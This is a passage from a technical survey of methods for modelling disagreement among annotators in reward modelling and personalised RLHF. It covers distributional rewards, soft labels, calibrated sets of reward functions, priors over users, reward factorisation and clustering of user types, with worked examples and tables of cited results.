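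The assumed shape also affects which answer a low quantile selects. Suppose 98% of people give an answer a reward of 5 and the other 2% give it −5, while everyone gives a bland answer 0. The first answer's true 1% quantile is −5, so comparing 1% quantiles favors the bland answer. If the model instead assumes a bell curve with the same mean and variance, the quantile is 1.5 and the comparison favors the first answer. The experiment's r² values also appear to depend on the assumed shape, since the categorical version gave 0.53 for harmlessness data alone, the same value the mean-and-variance version gave for the mixture. An r² value therefore means little by itself, though developers can use it to compare datasets within one version of the method.

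*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons don't determine the spread, even when every distribution is a bell curve. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every prediction unchanged. Low-quantile scores double too, so their ranking stays the same. But annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own scale without changing any prediction. A claim that people disagree more about one prompt than another therefore depends on how the model generalises between prompts.

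In a simulation with two annotators, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered each annotator's preferences without any record of who made which choice. This worked because the model included a correct description of how both annotators chose, which a developer with real data doesn't have.

Linking two judgments from the same person is a safer solution. With the same 60–40 split, 60% of people would choose A twice if their preferences were firm, but only 36% would if everyone wavered, choosing A with 60% probability each time. Subtracting the square of the overall share (0.6² = 0.36) from the share who choose A twice gives the variance, across people, in the probability of choosing A, which is 0.24 for firm preferences and 0 for wavering. Shirali and colleagues convert this into an approximate variance of rewards and use it to correct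 DPO. In a simulation with three user types, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise answer, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average reward. But linked judgments can be scarce. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* mentions a dataset from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

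### Training on the annotators' split

When several annotators judge the same pair, a developer can train on the share who chose A, which researchers call a soft label. If 3 of 4 annotators choose A, the loss is 0.75 times the usual loss for choosing A plus 0.25 times the usual loss for choosing B. This loss is lowest when the model predicts a 75% chance of A, which in a Bradley-Terry model means a reward difference of 1.1. Training on the majority's choice would keep increasing the difference.

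A soft label based on four people's votes comes from a small sample, so a 2-2 split is only weak evidence that opinion is evenly divided. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) studied this problem with image labels in *Same Target, Different Basins*. When each image had only a few annotations, training on individual votes worked better than training on soft labels. With the full set of annotations, the two methods worked equally well.

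Fang and colleagues combine soft labels with a way of determining the spread of each answer's bell curve. Each answer gets two extra labels, called anchors, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and above a high one. The chances of passing the two thresholds determine the curve's mean and standard deviation. For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1, an answer with an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 16% chance of passing the high one must have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

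The anchors came from AI systems, either an existing reward model or a DeepSeek model acting as a judge. Each answer got a single score, which determined both labels, so the anchors contain no information about whether people disagree over the answer. Asking several people to rate each answer as bad, normal or good would supply that information, and the same formulas would apply.

The anchors improved the reward models. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref reached 71.7% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, using Bradley-Terry with soft labels, 73.2% using bell curves without anchors, and 80.4% using bell curves with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On another test, PPE-P, the same anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. Some of the gain on RewardBench probably comes from the judge's knowledge of what a good answer is, which the other methods didn't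 receive. Low-quantile scoring helped again when Fang and colleagues used the model to pick the best of several answers, although they measured success by another reward model's score.

Tests of such methods can also give higher scores to less accurate predictions. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues) uses DPO to train a model on soft labels that combine judgments across several annotators and criteria. On contested pairs, its test gives the best score to a prediction of exactly 50%. If annotators split 75–25, a model that correctly predicts 75% scores 0.75 on that pair, while one that predicts 50% scores 1.

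### Sets of reward functions that match the split

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) represents disagreement with a small set of weighted reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the weighted share of functions that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A.

Three reward functions, one for each ranking and weighted 40%, 35% and 25%, exactly reproduce all three splits in the 40–35–25 cycle. A single reward function cannot represent this cycle.

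Pairwise calibration avoids the impossibility results because it requires only the splits, which anonymous comparisons do contain. However, many different sets fit the same data. Suppose every pair among A, B and C splits 50–50. Half the population might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so that B is nobody's favourite. The same splits could also arise if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, which would make B the favourite of half the population. Halpern and colleagues accept any calibrated set and note that finding people's favourites would require richer questions, such as asking annotators to rank several answers.

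These models also assume that each annotator has fixed preferences. If a 60–40 split comes from annotators who all lean slightly towards A, a calibrated set of reward functions still gives 40% of the weight to functions that favour B, although none of the annotators favour B.

Halpern and colleagues define a set's error as the squared gap between its split and the annotators' split, averaged over pairs, and prove that an error of ε needs a number of reward functions proportional to 1/ε. The reasoning is similar to that behind an opinion poll. If we draw 25 people at random and use their reward functions, the expected squared error is at most 1/(4 × 25) = 0.01, a typical gap of 10 percentage points. So at least one set of 25 must be that good, however large the population is. Halving the gap takes four times as many reward functions. The proof doesn't give a fast way to find a good set, and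 finding a perfect one is intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known splits.

A set of reward functions could match the population overall and still contain one that most people would find objectionable. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove extreme outliers with a limited loss of accuracy, but the guarantee is loose. If the typical gap is 10 points and the best single reward function disagrees with annotators a quarter of the time, another reward function counts as an outlier under the theorem only if it disagrees with them more than 80% of the time.

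The reward models are trained one after another. The first fits the soft labels, and each new one fits the error left by those before it, after which all the weights are adjusted. The experiments tested sets of up to eight reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a dataset of Reddit summaries, and PersonalLLM, where reward models stand in for annotators. In many cases, a set of two to four had a lower error on new prompts than any single reward function could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six. The members of a set also ranked new answers differently.

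That comparison is narrower than it sounds because it treats the single reward function's output as an all-or-nothing vote. On a pair that splits people 60–40, such a vote has a squared error of at least 0.4² = 0.16, while a single Bradley-Terry model that predicts 60% has none. The advantage of a set is that each member is a consistent ranking, which a developer can use to train a separate policy.

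### What developers can do with the spread

The most cautious way to use the distribution is to avoid contested answers, either by scoring each answer at a low quantile or by refusing. This suits requests for dangerous help, but it lets small minorities block an answer and ignores large benefits. In the financial-aid example, the 1% quantile for showing the Pell Grant information is −1, so the chatbot would leave it out. Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly sensitive issues, but they warn that too many refusals make a model less useful and that answers that look neutral can still be framed in a biased way.

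A developer with several policies can instead present several views. A grieving user might see both a religious and a secular reply, or one reply that combines them. Generating replies from four policies takes about four times the computation of generating one. Listing the replies side by side gives the user more to read and can make a rare opinion look as common as a popular one. Merging them keeps the text short but may produce a compromise that nobody wanted.

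Sampling a policy for each request, with probability proportional to its weight, preserves variety across many answers. Halpern and colleagues recommend this for creative work, but it satisfies fewer people. If 60% of users firmly prefer A and the rest prefer B, always giving A satisfies 60% of them, while sampling satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. The same user can also get conflicting answers on different days.

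Asking users what they want and choosing a policy to match could satisfy nearly everyone in that example. But asking takes time, some people have no settled preference, and others would have to reveal something private, such as their family's income. Halpern and colleagues also worry that very fine personalisation creates echo chambers, which is one reason they keep their sets small. Because the reward functions come from anonymous comparisons, they have no descriptions, so the developer has to work out which preferences each policy reflects before matching it to anyone.

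## Using priors to infer an individual's preferences

A system that adapts to individuals has to infer each person's preferences, usually from very little data, since an ordinary user may never compare two answers. Other people's judgments can partly make up for this because they show which preferences are common. The system can form a prior from these judgments and update it as the person gives their own. This works well for people with common preferences but badly for people with unusual ones, at least until they have given enough judgments.

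### How a prior changes an estimate

Suppose that one number describes a person's taste for brevity, and that people with higher numbers like shorter answers. Across the population, this number follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which serves as the prior. A user then rates several short answers, and each rating equals the user's number plus random noise with a variance of 4.

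The best estimate lies between the population mean and the average of the user's ratings. Each gets a weight proportional to 1 divided by its variance, and the average of n ratings has a noise variance of 4/n. With a population mean of 0, this works out as:

estimate = n / (n + 4) × the user's average rating

If the ratings average 2, the estimate is 0.4 after 1 rating, 1.0 after 4 and 1.8 after 36. The standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty falls from 1 before any ratings to 0.71 after 4 and 0.32 after 36. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model because it treats ratings as draws from a person and people as draws from a population.

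The system can learn the prior from data. It can estimate the noise from the variation within each person's ratings. Suppose the noise has a variance of 4 and many people give four ratings each. Noise then adds 4/4 = 1 to the variance of their averages. If those averages have a variance of 2, differences in taste must account for the other 1.

Most people whose four ratings average 2 have a taste below 2 and happened to give high ratings, so pulling the estimate down to 1.0 is right on average. But that estimate is too low for a user whose taste is 2, which is higher than about 98% of the population. A wider prior would pull the estimate down less, but would also let noise in the ratings affect it more. The table shows both effects after four ratings, with typical error measured as root-mean-square error.

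| Prior | Estimate if ratings average 2 | Typical error for a user at 0 | Typical error for a user at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Variance 4 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| None | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If tastes really have a variance of 1, the first prior has the lowest average error across the population, so a developer who cares about average accuracy will choose it. But about 8% of people have tastes more than 1.7 from the mean, and for them this prior does worse than ignoring the population.

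### Variational preference learning

People care about many things besides brevity, and developers don't know in advance which ones matter. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for learning them from data. The method describes each user by a hidden vector, a list of numbers with no preset meaning, and the prior is a probability distribution over these vectors. A neural network called an encoder takes a few of the user's comparisons and outputs a distribution over that user's vector. The reward model takes the vector as an extra input, so it can give the same answer different rewards for different users. The training data must show which comparisons came from the same person but needn't include demographic details.

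Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise:

E[log P(the user's choice | z)] − KL(q ‖ p)

Here z is the user's vector, p is the prior and q is the encoder's distribution. The first term is higher when the model predicts the user's choices accurately. The second is the same kind of penalty as in RLHF, but it keeps the encoder's distribution close to the prior rather than a policy close to its starting model. In the brevity example, the penalty is 0.60 for moving from the prior to the estimate after 4 ratings, and 2.32 for moving to the estimate after 36. Such a move is worthwhile only if it raises the first term by more than the penalty.

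Sometimes the encoder returns the prior for everyone, and the reward model stops using the vector and becomes an ordinary pooled reward model. Researchers call this posterior collapse. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kim and Kim that found it when users give little feedback, which is when a prior should be most useful.

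Comparisons also don't determine the scale of each user's rewards, and Poddar and colleagues found that different vectors produced rewards of very different sizes. This makes it harder to train a single policy that takes the vector as an input. In simulated robot tasks, they replaced each reward with the average predicted chance that the user would prefer that outcome to the others, which amounts to a Borda count for one person.

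The main language experiment used simulated users and UltraFeedback, a public dataset that contains scores for answers on several qualities. One user always preferred the more helpful answer, and another always preferred the more honest one. A harder version had four users, who each judged answers on one quality. In a simpler dataset about pets, two users agreed on the best and worst animals but disagreed on the order of the two in between. The table gives the share of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

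| Reward model | Pets, all pairs | Pets, contested pairs | Two users, GPT-2 | Two users, Llama 2 | Four users, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 95% | 63% | 50% | 47% | 53% |
| Distributional preference learning | 95% | 71% | 50% | 50% | 53% |
| Variational preference learning | 100% | 100% | 75% | 76% | 61% |

With two users, the pooled models do no better than guessing because the researchers kept only the pairs on which the users disagreed, so any single ranking is right for only one of them. Distributional preference learning doesn't help, since it estimates how rewards vary across the population but not where one user falls. The 25-point gain therefore shows that the encoder can usually tell two very different users apart after 2–8 comparisons, but not how much personalisation would improve predictions on an ordinary mixture of prompts, where people often agree.

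### Mixing a few shared reward functions

Another approach, reward factorisation, assumes that people care about the same few qualities but give them different weights. A user's reward for an answer is:

r = w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + … + w_K × φ_K

Each φ is a reward function that all users share, and each user has their own weights w. Suppose φ₁ measures brevity and φ₂ measures warmth. A short, cool answer scores 2 and 0 respectively, and a longer, warm answer scores 0 and 1. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the two answers rewards of 1.6 and 0.2, and chooses the short one 80% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. A user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 chooses the short answer 40% of the time.

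Training learns the shared functions and the weights together, from comparisons labelled by user. For a new user, the developer keeps the functions fixed and estimates only a few weights. Like the bell curve, the shared functions act as prior knowledge. The bell curve's influence fades as ratings accumulate, but if somebody cares about a quality that none of the functions measures, the model can't learn this from any number of comparisons.

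*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on people absent from the training data. The table compares its accuracy with that of a single pooled reward model.

| Test | New users | Comparisons from each | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated) | 1,000 | 9 | 86–93% | 93–96% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 | 50 | 60–64% | 66–67% |
| PRISM | 643 | About 4 | 61% | 71% |

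PersonalLLM creates each simulated user by mixing ten existing reward models with random weights, which is almost exactly what LoRe assumes about people. The simulated users are also perfectly consistent, and they compare their favourite of eight answers with their least favourite. Accuracy is much lower with real people, although some of that gap is unavoidable because people don't always repeat their own choices.

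The ten-point gain on PRISM is large given about four comparisons per person. PRISM's annotators each held their own conversations, so part of the gain may come from differences in what they asked about rather than in what they like.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, a system that reduces the number of comparisons a user has to make. It picks the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict, given the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights. If the user's earlier answers establish how much they care about length but not about formality, the next pair will differ in formality. In the paper's tests, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

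PReF also penalises large weights, which is equivalent to a bell-curve prior centred on zero. A user with zero weights has no preference between any two answers, so this prior pulls the estimate of each user's preferences towards indifference rather than towards the majority's taste.

Most of PReF's tests used language models to simulate users, each with two traits, such as a preference for long or formal answers. Personalised answers beat the model's ordinary ones 77% of the time after 5 comparisons, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. Variational preference learning did about as well after 5 comparisons, at 78%, but stopped improving at 80%. Bose and colleagues had found it slightly worse than the pooled model on PRISM's new users, so its performance relative to other methods depends a good deal on the test.

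Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons to train the system, then chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalised version for 15 more prompts. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is better evidence than results from simulated users, but the study did not control for changes that most people would like. For example, if most volunteers liked more concise answers than GPT-4o gives by default, a single concise policy might have done as well. Showing each volunteer some answers tailored to a different volunteer would have tested this.

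Lee and colleagues combine factorisation with a prior over users. From each comparison, the system estimates the user's position in a shared space and the variance of that estimate. It then averages the estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, as in the brevity example. The user's position determines the mix of shared reward functions. Lee and colleagues report higher accuracy than LoRe, PReF and variational preference learning on three benchmarks, including for new users.

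### Learning from a crowd without names

All these methods require information about which training comparisons came from the same person. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) try to do without it. Their annotators compare recordings of a simulated robot or car, and the system has to learn a policy for a new user from the crowd's anonymous choices and that user's answers.

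An encoder turns each recording into a vector. For every comparison, the system subtracts the losing recording's vector from the winner's. Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which these differences vary most. The system uses each direction and its opposite, because some people may like what others dislike.

A new user answers between 15 and 250 comparisons, depending on the task. Each direction's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to the user's choices. Suppose one direction assigns 90% to each choice and its opposite assigns 10%, while an irrelevant direction and its opposite both assign 50%. The four weights are 0.45, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25, and the last two cancel out because their directions are opposite. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the resulting reward.

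This is consistent with the proofs that anonymous comparisons hide the average reward, because the method never estimates how common a preference is. The crowd's choices contribute very little to the anonymous version, whose encoder trains without them. Swapping the winner and loser reverses the sign of a difference, which changes the spread along each direction only through its effect on the average difference. If the crowd's tastes roughly balance, the directions mainly describe how the recorded behaviours differ, and almost all the information about preferences comes from the new user.

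Kalra and colleagues tested the method on driving, reaching for a target, controlling a humanoid body and working in a kitchen. Every simulated user wanted exactly one thing, such as driving fast or opening the microwave. On the reaching task, the anonymous version predicted 94% of new choices, compared with 93% for a version that knew who made each training comparison and 55% for a pooled reward model. It still predicted 94% for users whose goal was missing from the training data. The kitchen results were less encouraging:

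| Possible kitchen tasks | Answers from the new user | Choices predicted, anonymous | Tasks completed, anonymous | Choices predicted, with identities | Tasks completed, with identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 90% | 33% | 100% | 83% |
| 3 | 90 | 83% | 24% | 84% | 80% |
| 4 | 180 | 72% | 5% | 78% | 66% |

With three possible tasks, the two versions predicted choices almost equally well, but the anonymous version completed less than a third as many tasks. Its success also varied widely between users. It opened the microwave in 70% of attempts for the user who wanted that, but for the users who wanted the other tasks, it moved the kettle in only 3% of attempts and never turned on the light. Ranking most pairs of recordings correctly is evidently not enough to produce the behaviour a user wants, which is a reason for caution about all the accuracy figures above.

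Kalra and colleagues also report beating variational preference learning on most measures, but this is weak evidence for their method. The variational method's encoder produced invalid numbers in some settings, and they got it to train on the humanoid task by giving it one comparison at a time, which provides little information about a user.

### Users with no history

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Liu, 2024) describes personalised RLHF, a framework that trains a user model together with either a reward model or, in a personalised form of DPO, a language model. The user model turns a user's identity into a vector. People in the training data get their own vectors, while new users without a history all get the same generic vector and therefore the same answers.

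Li and colleagues prove that pooled predictions are further from a minority's preferences than from a majority's. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group that chooses short answers 70% of the time, and the other 20% choose them 30% of the time. The pooled rate is 62%, which is 8 percentage points from the majority's rate and 32 from the minority's. The minority's gap widens as the majority grows. If a system starts everyone from the pooled prediction, minority users therefore have to supply more judgments before it suits them.

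Asking a few questions at the start would help, but people may not want to fill in a questionnaire before using a chatbot. Poddar and colleagues had simulated users answer questions from a fixed list in their experiment, and left learning from ordinary conversation to future work.

### Preferences that shift or waver

Most of these methods give each person the same weights in every situation. Suppose a user's taste for brevity is 3 when they ask about code and −3 when they ask about history. After 18 ratings on each subject, averaging 3 for code and −3 for history, the brevity model estimates a taste of 0 with a standard deviation of only 0.32, even though the user's taste isn't close to 0 on either subject.

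The model is overconfident because its uncertainty depends on the number of ratings and not on whether they agree. Lee and colleagues' averaging rule has the same property because it calculates each comparison's variance from that comparison alone. The estimate can therefore have the same uncertainty after two contradictory comparisons as after two that agree. Their training method partly compensates by giving less weight to pairs on which the reward functions in the user's mix disagree.

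A developer could instead estimate a person's taste separately for each subject, using their overall taste as the prior. The system would then need enough ratings on several subjects to learn how much that person's taste varies between them.

Inconsistency causes a related error. The brevity model assumes a noise variance of 4 for everybody. If a user's ratings waver more and the true variance is 16, four ratings averaging 2 should give an estimate of 0.4, but the model gives 1.0 because it treats some of the wavering as a preference for short answers. With comparisons, a user who has no preference and picks at random will choose the same style four times in a row 12.5% of the time. LoRe has no penalty on the weights, so four such choices can move nearly all the weight onto one reward function, and the system would then personalise to a preference the user does not have.

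Poddar and colleagues tested their encoder on unreliable answers by reversing some of each simulated user's comparisons. The encoder still beat the pooled model when 25% were reversed, and seeing more comparisons from the user helped. At 50%, when the answers contained no information, it was only as accurate as the pooled model. But all of these users had firm preferences underneath the errors, so the test didn't cover people who have none.

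The system could give a person's answers more or less weight depending on how consistently they answer repeated questions, but the repeats use up the few judgments a new user is willing to give. Each of PReF's volunteers made 15 comparisons, so using five of them for repeats would have left only ten different ones to learn their preferences from.

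## Modelling groups of users, known and unknown

Three comparisons from a new user reveal little about their individual tastes, but may be enough to show which kind of user they are. If a system has already learned from thousands of other people what that kind of user likes, it can adapt much sooner. Developers can use groups recorded in the data, such as country or age band, or infer user types from people's choices. What they can learn depends on the information recorded about annotators.

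| What the data record | What a developer can learn |
|---|---|
| One anonymous comparison per person | How the whole population splits on each pair |
| One anonymous choice among three answers per person | How preferences are spread across the population, under strong assumptions |
| Two comparisons from the same person | Roughly how much rewards vary, which helps to correct DPO |
| Several comparisons from each person | A set of user types and each person's likely type |
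| A judgment from every user type on every pair | The policy with the highest average reward |
| Each annotator's group | A reward model or policy for each group |

### When the data record each annotator's group

A developer who knows which group each user belongs to can fit a separate reward model to each group. One group's preferences then can't affect another group's rewards, but each model has to learn everything from its own group's comparisons, including what all the groups agree on.

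Alternatively, a single reward model can take the group's name as an extra input and learn shared preferences from all the data. But if a group appears in only a few comparisons, the model may barely use that group's name, because ignoring it reduces overall accuracy only slightly.

With partial sharing, all groups have a common reward function and each group adds a correction:

r(answer, group) = r_shared(answer) + d_group(answer)

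Training penalises large corrections, which has the same effect as a prior over individuals. A group's rewards can move far from the shared rewards only if the group has plenty of data.

Suppose group X supplies nearly all the comparisons and chooses short answers 70% of the time, while group Y supplies only 20 comparisons. A pooled model predicts about 70% for Y too. A separate model for Y predicts whatever share of Y's 20 choices happened to be short. A partially shared model might give two thirds of the weight to Y's own share and one third to X's. The table gives each model's typical error for Y in percentage points.

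| Model | If Y's true rate is 60% | If Y's true rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 10 | 30 |
| Separate | 11 | 11 |
| Partially shared | 8 | 12 |

Sharing helps when the groups are similar and does slight harm when they are very different. With 200 comparisons from Y, the separate model's error would fall to about 3.5 points and sharing would make little difference. Ali and colleagues trained on equal numbers of ratings from each group, so their results don't show how a small group would fare.

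### Comparing answers with a group's usual reward

Differences between user groups can also matter during policy training. Group relative policy optimisation samples a batch of answers to the same prompt and scores each one. It then subtracts the batch's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

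Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, instead normalise rewards using a running mean and standard deviation for each group of users. Suppose answers for one hard-to-please group have had an average reward of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and two new answers score 0.35 and 0.45. The standard method gives them advantages of −1 and +1. The personalised version gives +0.5 and +1.5, so training encourages both answers, because both score above the group's average.

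Researchers at Apple tested this on film-viewing records from about 6,000 people, whom they sorted into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation. They then gave a model with 8 billion parameters a user's profile and recent films, and asked it to pick which of four films that person watched next.

| Training method | Correct picks | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Standard group relative policy optimisation | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
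| One running average for everybody | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| Averages for each cluster, from the current batch only | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Running averages for each cluster | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

About a third of the 3.8-point gain came from using a running average at all, and the rest from keeping one for each cluster. Averages from the current batch did less well, which Wang and colleagues attribute to batches containing too few users from small clusters. Variational preference learning was almost as accurate as the personalised method but much less even across clusters. Elsewhere the paper gives lower scores for what appears to be the same test, 63.8% for the standard method and 65.8% for the personalised one.

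The explanation for the gain is less convincing. Wang and colleagues describe three groups who accept 90%, 50% and 10% of answers. Under the standard method, the average size of the advantage is 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6, so the middle group has the most influence on training. They say their method corrects this, but here each group's long-run mean and standard deviation match those of a typical batch, so the personalised formula gives the same three numbers. The gain may instead come from prompts that are easier or harder than usual for a given group.

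Other tests rewarded models for writing text that resembled a reference text. For book reviews, the groups were the reviews' star ratings, so one person could belong to several. AI judges preferred the personalised version's output 67–75% of the time on book reviews and 50–56% on descriptions of music. No people judged the results, so the study is better evidence about predicting what users do than about writing answers they like.

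### Inferring user types from choices

Suppose 10% of users are a concise type, who choose the concise answer 85% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 15% of the time. A new user picks a concise answer. Out of 1,000 users, 85 of the 100 concise-type users and 135 of the other 900 would do the same. The chance that this user is the concise type is therefore 85 / (85 + 135) = 39%. It rises to 78% after two such picks and 95% after three.

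Each concise pick multiplies the odds by 0.85 / 0.15 = 5.7, and each detailed pick divides them by the same number. A user with two concise picks and one detailed pick is back at 39%.

A developer wouldn't know the 10%, 85% and 15% in advance. Expectation-maximisation estimates these percentages and each user's type together by alternating between two steps. Suppose a very large number of users make three comparisons each, and the developer starts by guessing that there are two equally common types, one choosing concise answers 80% of the time and the other 20%.

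In the expectation step, the developer uses the current guess to calculate each user's chance of being the concise type. The table gives these chances under the starting guess and under the true values.

| Concise picks out of three | Share of users | Chance of concise type, starting guess | Chance of concise type, true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4% | 98% | 95% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 80% | 39% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 20% | 2% |
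| 0 | 55.3% | 2% | 0.1% |

In the maximisation step, the developer re-estimates the types, dividing each user's choices between them according to the user's probability of being each type. Someone with an 80% chance of being the concise type contributes 80% of their choices to that type and 20% to the other. The new estimate of the concise type's share is 0.064 × 0.98 + 0.084 × 0.80 + 0.298 × 0.20 + 0.553 × 0.02, or 20%. The estimated rates become 64% for the concise type and 11% for the other type.

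The developer then repeats both steps. A second round gives a share of 19% and rates of 65% and 12%. Progress is slow because three choices give little information about a person, but the estimates eventually settle at 10%, 85% and 15%.

Partial membership avoids an error made by hard clustering, a simpler method that puts each user entirely in their more likely type. Even if hard clustering started from the true values here, it would put only users with three concise picks in the concise type. It would then estimate that this type makes up 6% of users and always chooses concise answers.

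Both methods need enough comparisons from each person. If each person made only one, the data would give a single number, the 22% of choices that were concise. This example has three unknown numbers, and estimating them takes at least three comparable choices per person.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, AISTATS, 2026) combines expectation-maximisation with DPO. Its algorithm trains one copy of the starting model for each type of annotator. In the expectation step, it uses each copy's implied rewards to calculate the probability of an annotator's choices, and from these the probability that the annotator belongs to each type. In the maximisation step, it trains every copy with DPO on all the comparisons, weighting each comparison by the probability that its annotator belongs to that copy's type. The copies have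 to differ slightly at the start, because identical copies would receive identical updates and stay identical.

The copies can have separate parameters or share some of them. Sharing lets a rare type benefit from what the model learns from everyone else. The algorithm also assumes that all types see the same mix of prompts. Assigning prompts at random ensures this, but people in PRISM wrote their own. If programmers ask more coding questions and like short answers, the questions are evidence of a person's type that the algorithm doesn't use.

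### Two tests of separate reward models for inferred types

In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) applied hard clustering to real annotators, using 21 workers' comparisons of Reddit summaries. A 1.3-billion-parameter model learned a list of numbers for each worker along with the rewards. They used these lists to divide the workers into two clusters, then trained a reward model for each cluster.

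The pooled model predicted 52.1% of choices, and the cluster models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. The paper gives no margins of error, and all three results are close to guessing. The pooled models in the LoRe study got 60–64% on Reddit summaries, so the models here had probably learned little about anyone's preferences. Shashidhar and colleagues also don't give the pooled model's accuracy on each cluster, and one cluster may be easier to predict.

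The clusters may not be real. When each worker's list had eight numbers, Shashidhar and colleagues pointed to pairs of workers with similarities as high as 0.80 and as low as −0.88, on a scale from −1 to 1. But 21 workers make 210 pairs, and if the lists were random, about two pairs in total would have similarities above 0.8 or below −0.8. With 16 numbers per worker, they singled out different pairs as alike. They call the work preliminary.

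Simulated raters let researchers check inferred types against the true ones. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested Preference-Aware RLHF (PA-RLHF) on 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters. One group of 20 preferred concise answers, another detailed answers and the third technical answers, and raters followed their group's preference 80–85% of the time. The method sorted raters into three clusters by the answers they had preferred and fitted a simple reward model to each cluster.

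| Accuracy | Pooled reward model | PA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Group 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Group 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Group 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst group | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The overall gain is too large to be chance, although the pooled model was a weak baseline, doing worse than a coin flip. The smaller gap is less certain. The test set, made up of a quarter of the raters, has only about 80 comparisons per group, so each group's accuracy could be off by about 11 points either way.

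Gopinadh and colleagues call group 1 the majority and the other two minorities, and conclude that averaging lets majorities dominate. But all three groups had 20 raters, so the experiment can't show what happens when one group outnumbers another. It does show that separate reward models help when distinct types exist, though the researchers built those types into the experiment. They didn't train a policy.

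### What a third answer adds

Many datasets have only one judgment per person. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that if these judgments are anonymous comparisons between two answers, they can't determine how preferences are spread across a population, even with infinitely many users. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and consider a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite weights to the other half. Every comparison in this population splits 50–50, as it would if nobody cared about any of the features.

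Suppose three answers differ only in warmth. Each step from cool to neutral to warm adds 3 to the reward for half the population and subtracts 3 for the other half. The table compares this population with an indifferent one when people choose their favourite of all three.

| Population | Any two answers | Choose cool | Choose neutral | Choose warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50–50 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
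| Half like warmth, half dislike it | 50–50 | 47.6% | 4.7% | 47.6% |

Almost nobody in the divided population has the neutral answer as their favourite, and comparing two answers can't reveal that. Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem from economics to show that having each person choose their favourite of three answers, without ranking the other two, is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited users and enough variety in the answers. They also report that these ternary preferences gave better results than binary ones in their experiments.

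The same 47.6–4.7–47.6 split could arise if everybody disliked the neutral answer equally. Assuming that preferences are a weighted sum of features rules this out, because an answer with medium warmth then can't be worse than both the cooler and the warmer one. Without this assumption, the developer would also need some two-way comparisons, in which the neutral answer would lose 91% of the time if everybody disliked it, instead of 50%.

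*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) notes that researchers did not fully understand when data determine a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers whether a split may also come from people who would have declared a tie if the task had let them.

Some datasets, such as Community Alignment, already contain choices among more than two answers. Rankings like those in the InstructGPT data also contain this extra information, but a developer who splits them into anonymous pairs loses it.

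### Correcting DPO with two labels from the same person

A developer who plans to release a single policy may not need to identify types at all, only to find the policy with the highest average reward. Shirali and colleagues correct DPO for the variation in people's rewards by changing its formula to:

P(A beats B) ≈ σ(h) + ½ × σ″(h) × V

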